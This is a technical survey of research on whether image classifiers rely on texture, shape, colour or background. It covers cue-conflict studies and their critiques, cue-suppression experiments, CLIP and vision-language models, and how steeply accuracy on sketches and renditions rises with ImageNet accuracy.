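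Hermann and colleagues also looked for shape information inside networks that prefer texture. They froze ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier on the values in one of its last layers. This classifier identified the shape of a conflict image 66.2 percent of the time and the texture 80.9 percent of the time, while guessing would give about 6 percent. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was easier to recover than texture. So the networks encode shape, but their final layers make little use of it when texture indicates a different class.

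### From texture preference to failures on sketches

It is tempting to conclude that networks fail on sketches because they prefer texture and sketches have none. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that their finding may explain why networks have trouble with objects that lack texture. The argument needs four premises:

1. When shape and texture disagree, the network usually goes with texture. The experiment tests this directly.
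2. The network also depends mainly on texture in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. The experiment doesn't test this, because shape and texture disagree in every image it scores.
3. Without texture, the network can't recognize the object from its shape. The experiment doesn't test this either, because every image has texture.
4. The missing texture causes the errors on sketches, as opposed to something else about sketches. The experiment includes no sketches.

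A network that prefers texture can still recognize objects by shape. Suppose a network gives three points to the class matching the texture and two points to the class matching the shape. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" always wins by three to two, so the shape bias is zero. On a pencil drawing of a cat, "cat" gets two points and no other class gets any, so the network is still right about every clear drawing. A different network might give 0.2 points for shape and 0.1 for texture. Its shape bias would be 100 percent, but any stray pencil mark on a drawing might outweigh its weak evidence for "cat".

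The low accuracy on silhouettes and edges supports the claim that networks can't classify images by shape alone, although the accuracy may also be low because such pictures are unfamiliar to them. ResNet-50 provides some evidence against the claim, since a different final layer can recover a good deal of shape information from the network.

Errors on sketches could have several causes besides missing texture. ImageNet-Sketch pictures also lack colour and mostly lack background, and their outlines have been redrawn. The gain from colour distortion suggests that missing colour explains part of the drop in accuracy. To find out how much a network depends on each cue, researchers have to suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy falls, which the cue conflict experiment was not designed to do.

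### Faults in the images

The claim that texture wins depends on the conflict images being fair, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many are not. Style transfer doesn't let researchers set the strength of the two cues, so one may overwhelm the other. In one image, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard is unrecognizable. The method also lets shape leak into the texture. For example, a "clock" texture made from a photograph of many clocks contains round outlines.

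Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. They got the shape right 78 percent of the time and the texture 42 percent. To measure how far people agreed with each other, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the average share of pairs of people who give the same answer for an image and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people used the 16 classes about equally often, 0.29 means that two people named the same texture roughly a third of the time.

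This weakens the comparison between people and networks, because the human shape bias of 95.9 percent might partly reflect textures that people couldn't identify. In the original experiment, people recognized nearly all the texture photographs on their own, so the textures seem to become hard to identify when style transfer puts them on another object. The networks' preference for texture is harder to explain this way, since badly rendered textures should make them choose texture less often.

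Conflict images also contain much more texture than a real animal would show, because the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on the images with the background texture masked out. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially, although the models hadn't changed. For ordinary networks, masking the background raised shape bias about as much as training on stylized pictures did.

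Doshi and colleagues conclude that the score partly measures how much texture surrounds the object. Masking probably also makes the outline easier to see against a plain background, so some of the increase may come from stronger shape evidence. In either case, a shape bias of 22 percent depends on both the network and the pictures used to test it. There was a hint of this in the original study, where the networks' preference for texture was also weaker when Geirhos and colleagues cut elephant skin into the silhouette of another object and put it on a white background.

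### Faults in the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so models with very different abilities can have the same shape bias. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model that matches the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent, and another that matches the shape in 80 percent and the texture in 20 percent. Both have a shape bias of 80 percent. The ratio also rises when a model gets worse at texture, even if it gets no better at shape.

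Kim and colleagues' third complaint concerns how the score restricts a network's answers to 16 categories. If a network's top three guesses for an image are rabbit, cat and dog, the score treats the answer as "cat" because rabbit isn't one of the categories. Across the convolutional networks they tested, this restriction raised average accuracy on the shape from 4 to 20 percent and on the texture from 21 to 30 percent. But it hardly affects the shape bias of ResNet-50, which is a little under 20 percent with all 1,000 labels and 22 percent with the restricted list.

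Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue by itself. The shape images are white contours on black. The texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object, so they contain no outline. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, with 300 source images per class. People agreed much more on these pictures, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

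In place of a simple count of correct answers, REFINED-BIAS uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among all the network's guesses for image $i$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

In the sensitivity scores, a correct first guess contributes 1, a correct second guess 1/2, and so on. ResNet-50's scores are nearly equal, at 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, but the same network looks heavily biased towards texture on the old images.

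The new scores show that some of the old results were misleading. One ResNet-50, trained to withstand fairly large deliberate pixel changes, has a shape bias of 74 percent on the old images, which makes it look much more like a person than the ordinary network does. But its shape sensitivity, 0.43, and its texture sensitivity are both lower than the ordinary network's, so it is worse at recognizing objects from either cue alone.

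Still, the tie on REFINED-BIAS doesn't show that the old result was wrong. Kim and colleagues chose different classes for shape and texture, picking ones in which the relevant cue was easy to recognize. How well a network recognizes an hourglass is little evidence of how well it would recognize the outline of a bear. The new set also has no images in which shape and texture conflict, so it measures what a network can do with each cue when nothing contradicts it. A network could be equally good at both and still follow texture when they disagree.

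Doshi and colleagues use visual anagrams as another way to measure models' use of shape. An image generator produces 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both pictures have the same pieces, a model can't tell them apart by local texture. A model scores only if it gets both pictures in a pair right, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1 percent of the time. Across the 86 models, this score correlates with shape bias at 0.64. Training on stylized pictures or on deliberate pixel changes raised shape bias a lot but raised the anagram score little or not at all.

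### CLIP, large transformers and vision-language models

More broadly trained models prefer texture less. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, put the shape bias of a large CLIP model at about 60 percent, between ResNet-50's 22 and the human 96. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, say that their model's shape and texture preferences matched human perception better than those of any earlier model. (A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information across them.)

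On the old images, Kim and colleagues found no significant preference for shape or texture in two of three models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. With REFINED-BIAS, all three significantly favoured shape. This disagreement between the tests is a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points on the old score.

The anagrams separate the effect of training from the effect of design more clearly. Doshi and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size, one trained on labelled photographs and the other, SigLIP, on images and their captions. Their ImageNet accuracies were close, at 76.4 and 75.0 percent. The model trained on labels got both pictures right in 23.6 percent of the anagram pairs, while SigLIP did so in 77.8 percent. Language may not be the reason, because DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels or captions, also scored near the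 top.

Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which combine an image network, often CLIP's, with a language model to answer questions about a picture. When they asked these models to pick one of the 16 classes from a list, shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent. Most models scored above CLIP, and none reached the human level. When the models described the image in their own words, average shape bias was slightly higher, at 63.9 percent compared with 61.6. The tested systems, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently.

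The wording of the question can change these scores. Gavrikov and colleagues told models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also had a separate language model repeatedly write new instructions, using the resulting scores as feedback. By changing only the instructions, they varied the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, from 49 to 72 percent, with little change in overall accuracy. The search used the test images, so the full range might not carry over to new pictures.

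Requests for texture generally had more effect than requests for shape, probably because the models already leaned towards shape. People respond similarly. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture, the participants' shape bias fell from 96 to about 70 percent. Telling them to ignore the texture hardly changed it.

This flexibility doesn't show in the models' confidence. For most conflict images, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, another of the vision-language models, assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. Its top two answers were the classes of the shape and the texture in only 17.7 percent of cases. A model that gives "cat" a near-zero probability may still have information about the cat's shape, since its answer to a different question can sometimes reflect that shape.

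## How much accuracy is lost when texture, colour or background is removed

Cue reliance is the accuracy a model loses when researchers suppress one cue in a set of images and keep the others. If $A$ is the model's accuracy on the original photographs and $A_{-c}$ is its accuracy on the same photographs with cue $c$ suppressed, its reliance on that cue is $A - A_{-c}$. Some studies instead report the share of accuracy the model retains, $A_{-c}/A$.

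A model can prefer a cue without relying on it much. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 cat photographs correctly. When the same cats are given elephant skin, it labels 80 of them "elephant", so it strongly prefers texture to shape. But when a filter smooths away the fur in the original photographs, it still labels 86 correctly. Accuracy falls by only 4 points because the cat's shape is enough when no other cue conflicts with it.

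A network that favours shape can still classify poorly when only shape is left. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, compared an ordinary ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with one trained to withstand deliberate pixel changes. The second network had a shape bias of 57 percent, compared with 21 percent for the ordinary one. But it classified only 4.4 percent of edge drawings correctly, while the ordinary network classified 10.8 percent correctly. It also lost more accuracy when the pictures were turned grey.

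The accuracy lost when a cue is removed can also understate how much a model uses that cue. If a model can recognize a cat from either its fur or its outline, removing only one of them won't lower accuracy, but removing both would reduce it to chance.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured reliance in people and 12 networks. ("CNN" is short for convolutional neural network.) They altered each photograph in four ways:

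- To suppress global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To suppress local shape, meaning the shape of an object's parts, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur but keeps most sharp borders.
- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

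The experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose a category for each one. No one saw two versions of the same picture. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that people and some of the networks retained.

| | Original accuracy | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
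|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 92.9 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

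The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. People's accuracy also fell most without local shape, but far less than the network's. CLIP came closest to people on every change except the loss of colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the difference must come from training. But modern training doesn't always help, as with EfficientNet's score on local shape. Some modern methods erase or replace parts of the training photographs, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may prepare a network for shuffled tiles in particular.

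The losses were larger across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 lost an average of 38 percent of its accuracy per class when texture was smoothed, nearly double the loss on the 800 selected photographs, and 76 percent when local shape was removed. Those photographs had been chosen to be easy for a ResNet-50, and telling 16 broad categories apart requires less surface detail than telling 1,000 narrow ones apart. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88 percent of classes. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall, which the network may be able to recognize from a small tile alone.

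Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on medical and aerial images, with five datasets of each kind. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they adjusted the retained share for chance:

$$R = \frac{A_{-c}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A-A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

A value of 1 means no accuracy is lost, and 0 means the network does no better than guessing. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, which can be diagnostic in skin and tissue images. Networks for aerial images depended more on texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns from above. Networks with the same design can therefore rely on different cues, depending on which ones predict the labels in their training data.

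### Does this contradict the cue conflict result?

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and mostly use local shape. Their result is evidence against the idea that networks need texture to recognize ordinary photographs, which the cue conflict experiment did not test. It doesn't show that networks would classify by shape when shape and texture conflict, because none of their pictures contained such a conflict.

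The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Burgert and colleagues use the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and they count the shape of a part as local shape. The textures in the cue conflict images could include whole objects, such as the many clocks in a "clock" texture, so Burgert and colleagues suggest that networks in that experiment may have been using local shape. The two studies agree more about the overall outline than their titles imply. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83 percent of its accuracy when the nine large tiles were out of order, so it can often do without the object's global arrangement.

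The claim that local shape matters more than texture is less secure, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured how much fine detail and edge structure each one preserved. By these measures, a nearly identical bilateral filter left 52 percent of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18 percent of the shape. Even a network that used both cues equally would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

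Shuffling also adds seams between the tiles. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the seams alone cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 54 percent, compared with 7 percent for full shuffling, so about half of the loss appeared with every tile still in place. For ConvNeXtV2 the figures were 91 and 35 percent, so seams explain much less of its loss. The test isn't a perfect control, since the added lines also interrupt real edges.

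A network can score poorly on shuffled tiles even when the tiles contain enough information to identify the image. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet, trained to use patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately, had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 86.4 percent of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 learns to combine information across larger areas, and shuffling disrupts that.

Burgert and colleagues also question the human results from the cue conflict experiment. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead, but they didn't repeat the conflict test, so their study can't show how much the icons mattered.

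### Greyscale pictures, edges and silhouettes

Networks matched people on greyscale versions of the 160 pictures that Geirhos and colleagues edited, but did far worse than people on silhouettes and edges. Kihara and colleagues applied similar edits to the whole ImageNet validation set and tested the ordinary ResNet-34 on all 1,000 classes.

| Version of the photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.9 |
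| Greyscale | 62.5 |
| Black and white only | 41.4 |
| Edges | 10.8 |
| Silhouettes | 3.3 |

Removing colour lowered accuracy by 11.4 points here, but by almost nothing on the 160 pictures. Colour probably helps more with telling apart similar birds or snakes, or finding an object in a cluttered scene, than with sorting single objects on white backgrounds into 16 categories.

Kihara and colleagues also rotated the hues of the photographs, so that a red object might turn green. The network's accuracy averaged about 60.5 percent across nine rotations, only two points below its greyscale score, although some rotations lowered it much more than others.

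The black-and-white version turns each pixel fully black or white, depending on its brightness. This removes shading and much of the texture but leaves large light and dark areas. Accuracy falls by another 21 points, and then by about 31 more when only edges remain. As with the smaller set, these drops can't be cleanly attributed to separate cues.

The silhouette score is very low, but the task may be close to impossible. Many of ImageNet's dog breeds have similar outlines, for example, and a program extracted the silhouettes without any correction by hand. Without a human score on the same 1,000-class task, it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to the network.

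The same ResNet-34 scored 23.7 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, more than twice its score on edges, even though both sets lack colour. This is probably because an edge detector traces every sharp change in brightness, including grass and shadows, while someone drawing a dog usually leaves those out. Many sketches also have shading. Edge pictures are therefore a poor substitute for real drawings when estimating how well a network will do.

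### Changing the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a test set called ImageNet-9 to separate objects from their backgrounds. It groups ImageNet classes into nine broader classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs in each. A segmentation program cut out the objects, and the researchers removed bad cut-outs by hand. They put the objects on a black background or on backgrounds from other photographs.

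The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of photographs from the same nine classes.

| Test picture | Background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | From another photograph of the same class | 89.9 |
| Only-FG | Black | 84.1 |
| Mixed-Rand | From a random class | 75.6 |
| Mixed-Next | Always from one particular wrong class | 71.2 |
| Only-BG-T | Unchanged, with more background covering the object | 43.6 |

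The fairest measure of reliance on background is the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is 14.3 points here. Both sets contain pasted objects with rough edges, but only Mixed-Same has backgrounds that match the label. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs gives a loss of 20.7 points, but part of that loss comes from cutting and pasting.

A black background lowered accuracy less than a random one, probably because a random background contains evidence for some class, while black contains very little. Backgrounds from one consistently wrong class lowered accuracy by a further 4.4 points. With the object covered, the network was still right 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing.

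Networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on background than networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same for five ImageNet-trained networks, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine classes. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, for example, scored 82.3 percent on Mixed-Same and 76.3 percent on Mixed-Rand. They tested finer class labels and more data as possible explanations, but neither made much difference.

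Xiao and colleagues also estimate that a network needs the background to classify about 35 percent of the photographs correctly. They count a photograph when the network gets the original right but fails on the Mixed-Rand version, so damage from pasting the object onto a new background inflates the estimate. They also found that 87.5 percent of objects could be misclassified when each was shown against the worst background available for it, which a network would rarely meet by chance.

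Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on every version of the images, including those showing only the background. From weaker to stronger networks, accuracy rose faster on random backgrounds than on matching ones, so the gap between the two tended to shrink. Better networks therefore got more information from backgrounds but depended on them less, which is possible because they also recognized the objects better.

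### ObjectNet

ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests changes of background with new photographs rather than by cutting and pasting. The photographs show everyday objects in unusual rooms, rotated into unfamiliar positions and seen from odd viewpoints. For example, a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The objects keep their real texture and colour, and their outlines change only because of the pose and camera angle.

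The losses are large. Radford and colleagues report that ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, scores 76.2 percent on ImageNet and 32.6 percent on ObjectNet, although the two scores are measured on different classes. The gap doesn't show that the model relies on background, because the room, the object's rotation and the viewpoint all change together in ObjectNet.

Accuracy on ImageNet still strongly predicts accuracy on ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues found that a line fitted to the two accuracies explained 95 percent of the variation among standard models, though CLIP lies above that line. Accuracy can therefore fall a long way, and predictably, even when texture and colour are intact.

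### CLIP and animals in unusual places

Qizhou Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal in 2024 to test whether CLIP relies on backgrounds. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the set contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife. One part shows each animal in a typical setting and the other in an unusual one, such as grass for a polar bear.

CLIP models are less accurate when animals appear in unusual settings, but later work disputes that the background is the cause. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a drop of more than 5 points for every CLIP model in the original study. It then applies OCCAM, which isolates the object before classifying it, and the drops for two large models remain at about 10 and 6 points. If the background had caused these drops, isolating the animal should have made them much smaller.

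*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by masking groups of pixels and measuring how CLIP's predictions change. It attributes the errors to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar species. For example, a polar bear on grass may be farther from the camera than one on snow. The paper introduces COVAR, a benchmark that varies these factors systematically, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it.

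Despite these replies, CLIP may still rely on backgrounds. A better-controlled test uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures with cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CLIP classified 88.3 percent of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1 percent on land. For landbirds, accuracy fell from 99.1 percent on land to 90.5 percent on water. The birds were the same on both backgrounds, so pose and species can't explain the drops. But the task has only two classes, each strongly tied to a background, so the losses may be smaller on a task like ImageNet.

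Results for CLIP were more favourable in *From What to How* (2025), which tested whether models score pictures of a class higher than pictures containing only something that often appears with it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. CLIP was much worse at handling ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and text inside pictures.

### Which losses can be compared

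Comparisons are safest when the network, the photographs and the list of classes stay the same. In the study by Burgert and colleagues, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 7 points of accuracy from removing colour, 16 from shuffling large tiles, 20 from smoothing texture and 69 from shuffling small tiles.

The evidence that texture matters more than colour is fairly strong. The filter reduced accuracy more than greyscale conversion did, even though it left about half the texture and greyscale conversion removed all the colour. On the full ImageNet set, texture mattered more than colour in 78 percent of classes. Local shape appeared to matter more than texture, but this result is harder to interpret because shape lost a larger share of its information than texture did, and the shuffled pictures had seams.

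The 6-point loss from random backgrounds can't be ranked against these figures because ImageNet-9 uses different photographs and only nine classes, and its measure corrects for the effect of pasting. To rank background against texture, researchers would need to suppress each in the same photographs and control for the damage each edit causes.

The accuracy lost by removing each cue alone can't simply be added up to predict accuracy on drawings. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and barely better than guessing with only colour. The ResNet-34 that lost 11 points on greyscale photographs scored 50 points lower on sketches than on photographs. Some of the other 39 points may be lost because sketches remove texture and background together, so neither can make up for the loss of the other.

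## How steep the accuracy lines are on renditions and sketches

In published results, sketch accuracy rises slowly with ImageNet accuracy only for weak classifiers, and only when accuracy is measured in percentage points. The accuracy line should be shallow if networks get better at photographs mainly by learning more about fur, feathers and backgrounds, because little of that improvement should carry over to pencil drawings.

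### The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch plots

Taori and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, using logit scales on both axes. They fitted each line only to standard models, which range from AlexNet, with 56.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, to the much more accurate EfficientNets. The ImageNet-Sketch plot uses all 1,000 classes, while the horizontal axis of the ImageNet-R plot covers only the 200 classes that have renditions.

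Taori and colleagues give no slope or r² for either plot, but their other figures fix one point on the ImageNet-R line. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on heavily distorted photographs, and it scored 92.0 percent on photographs of the 200 classes and 46.8 percent on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues put its effective robustness at 10.2 points, so the line must pass through about 36.6 percent at an ImageNet accuracy of 92.0 percent. A model at that point gives 11.5 right answers for every wrong one on photographs and 0.58 on renditions. The odds of a right answer are therefore about 20 times lower on renditions, an offset of 3.0 logits.

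Hendrycks and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.1 percent on the photographs and 36.1 percent on the renditions, while the larger ResNet-152 scores 93.2 and 41.3 percent. Between these two models, ImageNet-R accuracy rises by 4.7 points for each point on ImageNet, or 1.36 logits per logit. Two models this close together give a poor estimate of the slope, but it doesn't suggest a shallow line.

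### A worked slope

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report a wider range of accuracies in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs and called the result ImageNet-Captions. In one experiment, they ignored the text and trained ordinary classifiers with the same network design on 10 to 100 percent of the photographs, so only the amount of data varied.

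With 10 percent of the data, the classifier scored 12.9 percent on ImageNet and 1.0 percent on ImageNet-Sketch. With all of it, the scores were 48.7 and 10.8. In percentage points, the slope is

$$\frac{10.8-1.0}{48.7-12.9} = \frac{9.8}{35.8} = 0.27.$$

On the logit scale, ImageNet accuracy rises by 1.858, from $\ln(0.129/0.871) = -1.910$ to $\ln(0.487/0.513) = -0.052$. Sketch accuracy rises by 2.484, from $-4.595$ to $-2.111$. The slope is $2.484/1.858 = 1.34$, so the line through these two classifiers is steeper than the diagonal in logits, although it looks very shallow in percentage points.

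The table repeats the calculation for four test sets.

| Test set | Accuracy with 10% of data | Accuracy with 100% | Slope in points | Slope in logits | Slope in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ObjectNet | 3.0 | 15.8 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.0 | 21.6 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.0 | 10.8 | 0.27 | 1.34 | 0.99 |

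In percentage points, the sketch slope is about a third of the slope for ImageNetV2, the set of new photographs. In probits the two slopes are nearly equal, and in logits the sketch slope is larger. The logit and probit results differ most for sketches because an accuracy of 1 percent is far out in the tail, where logits stretch the scale more than probits do. ObjectNet also has a shallow slope in percentage points, even though its photographs keep the objects' real texture and colour. A shallow slope in percentage points is therefore not specific to pictures that lack those cues.

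The offset sets the sketches apart. For the classifier trained on all the data, accuracy lies 0.35 logits below the diagonal on ImageNetV2, 1.24 on ImageNet-R and 2.06 on ImageNet-Sketch. Moving from ImageNet photographs to sketches divides the odds of a right answer by nearly 8, compared with 1.4 for moving to the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

A line always fits two points perfectly, so testing the fit requires the classifiers in between. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers on seven amounts of data. Least-squares lines through all seven have logit slopes of 0.89 for ImageNet-R and 1.34 for sketches, the same as the two-point values, and r² is above 0.99 for both.

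### Why the slope in points changes along the line

Even for these seven classifiers, sketch accuracy doesn't follow a straight line in percentage points. Between 10 and 20 percent of the data, it rises by 0.12 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy, compared with 0.39 points between 60 and 80 percent of the data.

A straight line in logits produces this curve. Let $x$ be the ImageNet accuracy, $y$ the shifted accuracy on the line, both as fractions, and $b$ the logit slope. A small change $dx$ in accuracy changes its logit by $dx/(x(1-x))$, so the slope in points is

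$$\frac{dy}{dx} = b\,\frac{y(1-y)}{x(1-x)}.$$

$y(1-y)$ is largest when $y$ is 50 percent and shrinks as $y$ approaches 0 or 100 percent. The fraction is therefore small when $x$ is near 50 percent and $y$ is near zero, which makes the line look shallow in percentage points, but it exceeds 1 when $x$ is high and $y$ is nearer the middle, which makes the same line look steep.

With $b = 1.34$, the formula gives a slope of 0.12 for a classifier at 12.9 percent on ImageNet and 1.0 percent on sketches, and 1.8 for one at 80 percent on ImageNet and 30 percent on sketches. A slope quoted in points therefore depends as much on how accurate the models were as on how well their improvement carries over to sketches.

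### Stronger models

The formula predicts that strong models should gain more than one point on renditions and sketches for each point they gain on ImageNet. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracies for 55 models, 24 of which had only normal supervised training on the 1,000-class ImageNet set. The 24 range from VGG13, an older convolutional network with 69.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, to ConvNeXt-L, a modern one with 84.3 percent. Eleven of the 24 are transformers.

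Least-squares fits to those 24 models give the slopes below. The last two columns show where each logit line lies at 80 percent ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | Slope in points | Slope in logits | r² in logits | Line's prediction (%) | Offset in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 68.4 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.73 | 1.26 | 0.94 | 41.8 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.52 | 1.34 | 0.94 | 29.5 | 2.3 |
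| Stylized-ImageNet | 1.42 | 2.59 | 0.88 | 13.3 | 3.3 |

None of these lines is shallow when accuracy is measured in percentage points. On that scale, the sketch slope is more than five times the slope for the ImageNet-Captions classifiers, although the logit slopes round to the same value. That match is partly luck, since the two groups differ in design and training, but it suggests that the ImageNet-Captions slope was shallow in percentage points because the weaker classifiers had low accuracies.

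Between VGG13 and ConvNeXt-L, the slopes on a probit scale are 1.51 for ImageNet-R and 1.56 for ImageNet-Sketch, so the choice of logits doesn't explain the steepness either.

The logit slopes for renditions and sketches are above 1, so the lines approach the diagonal as models improve, but very slowly. If both lines continued straight, they would reach the diagonal at an ImageNet accuracy above 99.9 percent. That is a long extrapolation, and wrong labels in the ImageNet test set make such an accuracy unreachable. A standard model therefore can't be expected to eliminate the offset just by getting better at photographs.

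Comparing these 24 models doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that newer networks such as ConvNeXt and Swin, a type of transformer, were trained with methods that the older ones lacked, including blending pairs of photographs and randomly transforming images. These methods may help with sketches directly, as well as by improving recognition of photographs, and the direct benefit would make the line steeper.

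Another comparison keeps the design fixed, using ten versions of ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper include, all trained with newer recipes. On average, these score 3.4 points higher than the original on ImageNet, 4.4 higher on ImageNet-R and 5.0 higher on ImageNet-Sketch. In logits, the slope from the original to the average of the ten is about 0.9 for ImageNet-R and 1.3 for ImageNet-Sketch. Across the three comparisons, the ImageNet-R slope is a little below 1 in two and above 1 in the third, while the sketch slope is about 1.3 in all three.

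### The chance floor

A classifier that guesses at random is right 0.1 percent of the time with 1,000 classes and 0.5 percent of the time with 200. Even a very weak classifier's shifted accuracy can hardly fall below this floor. If a group includes models near the floor, the bottom of the line flattens because their ImageNet accuracy continues to fall while their shifted accuracy does not.

Suppose a classifier recognizes a fraction $q$ of the images and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is $p = q + (1-q)c$, so

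$$q = \frac{p-c}{1-c}.$$

For the classifier with 1.0 percent accuracy on sketches, $q$ is 0.90 percent. Applying the correction to all the accuracies in the worked example raises the logit slope from 1.34 to 1.38 for sketches and from 0.89 to 0.93 for ImageNet-R, assuming that guesses on ImageNet-R are among 200 classes. The correction therefore makes little difference in this example, but it would matter for weaker classifiers. The sketch line, if extended downwards, reaches 0.1 percent at an ImageNet accuracy of about 2.6 percent. Below that it would predict worse results than guessing, so the true relation has to bend somewhere above that point.

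The accuracy line for ImageNet-A, the set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, clearly bends at ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored close to the 0.5 percent floor, while for stronger models each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They fitted separate lines on either side of ResNet-50. The bend comes mainly from how the images were selected. Nobody used a model to filter ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so there is no reason to expect the same bend in their lines.

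### Two hundred classes or a thousand

Many published tables list ImageNet-R accuracy on 200 classes beside ImageNet accuracy on all 1,000. The fits to the models of Liu and colleagues have the same mismatch, and the two ResNets show how much it matters.

| ImageNet accuracy measured on | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ImageNet-R slope in points | Slope in logits | ResNet-50's offset in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
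| 200 classes (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 92.1 | 93.2 | 4.7 | 1.36 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 classes (Liu and colleagues) | 75.9 | 78.2 | 2.2 | 1.67 | 1.7 |

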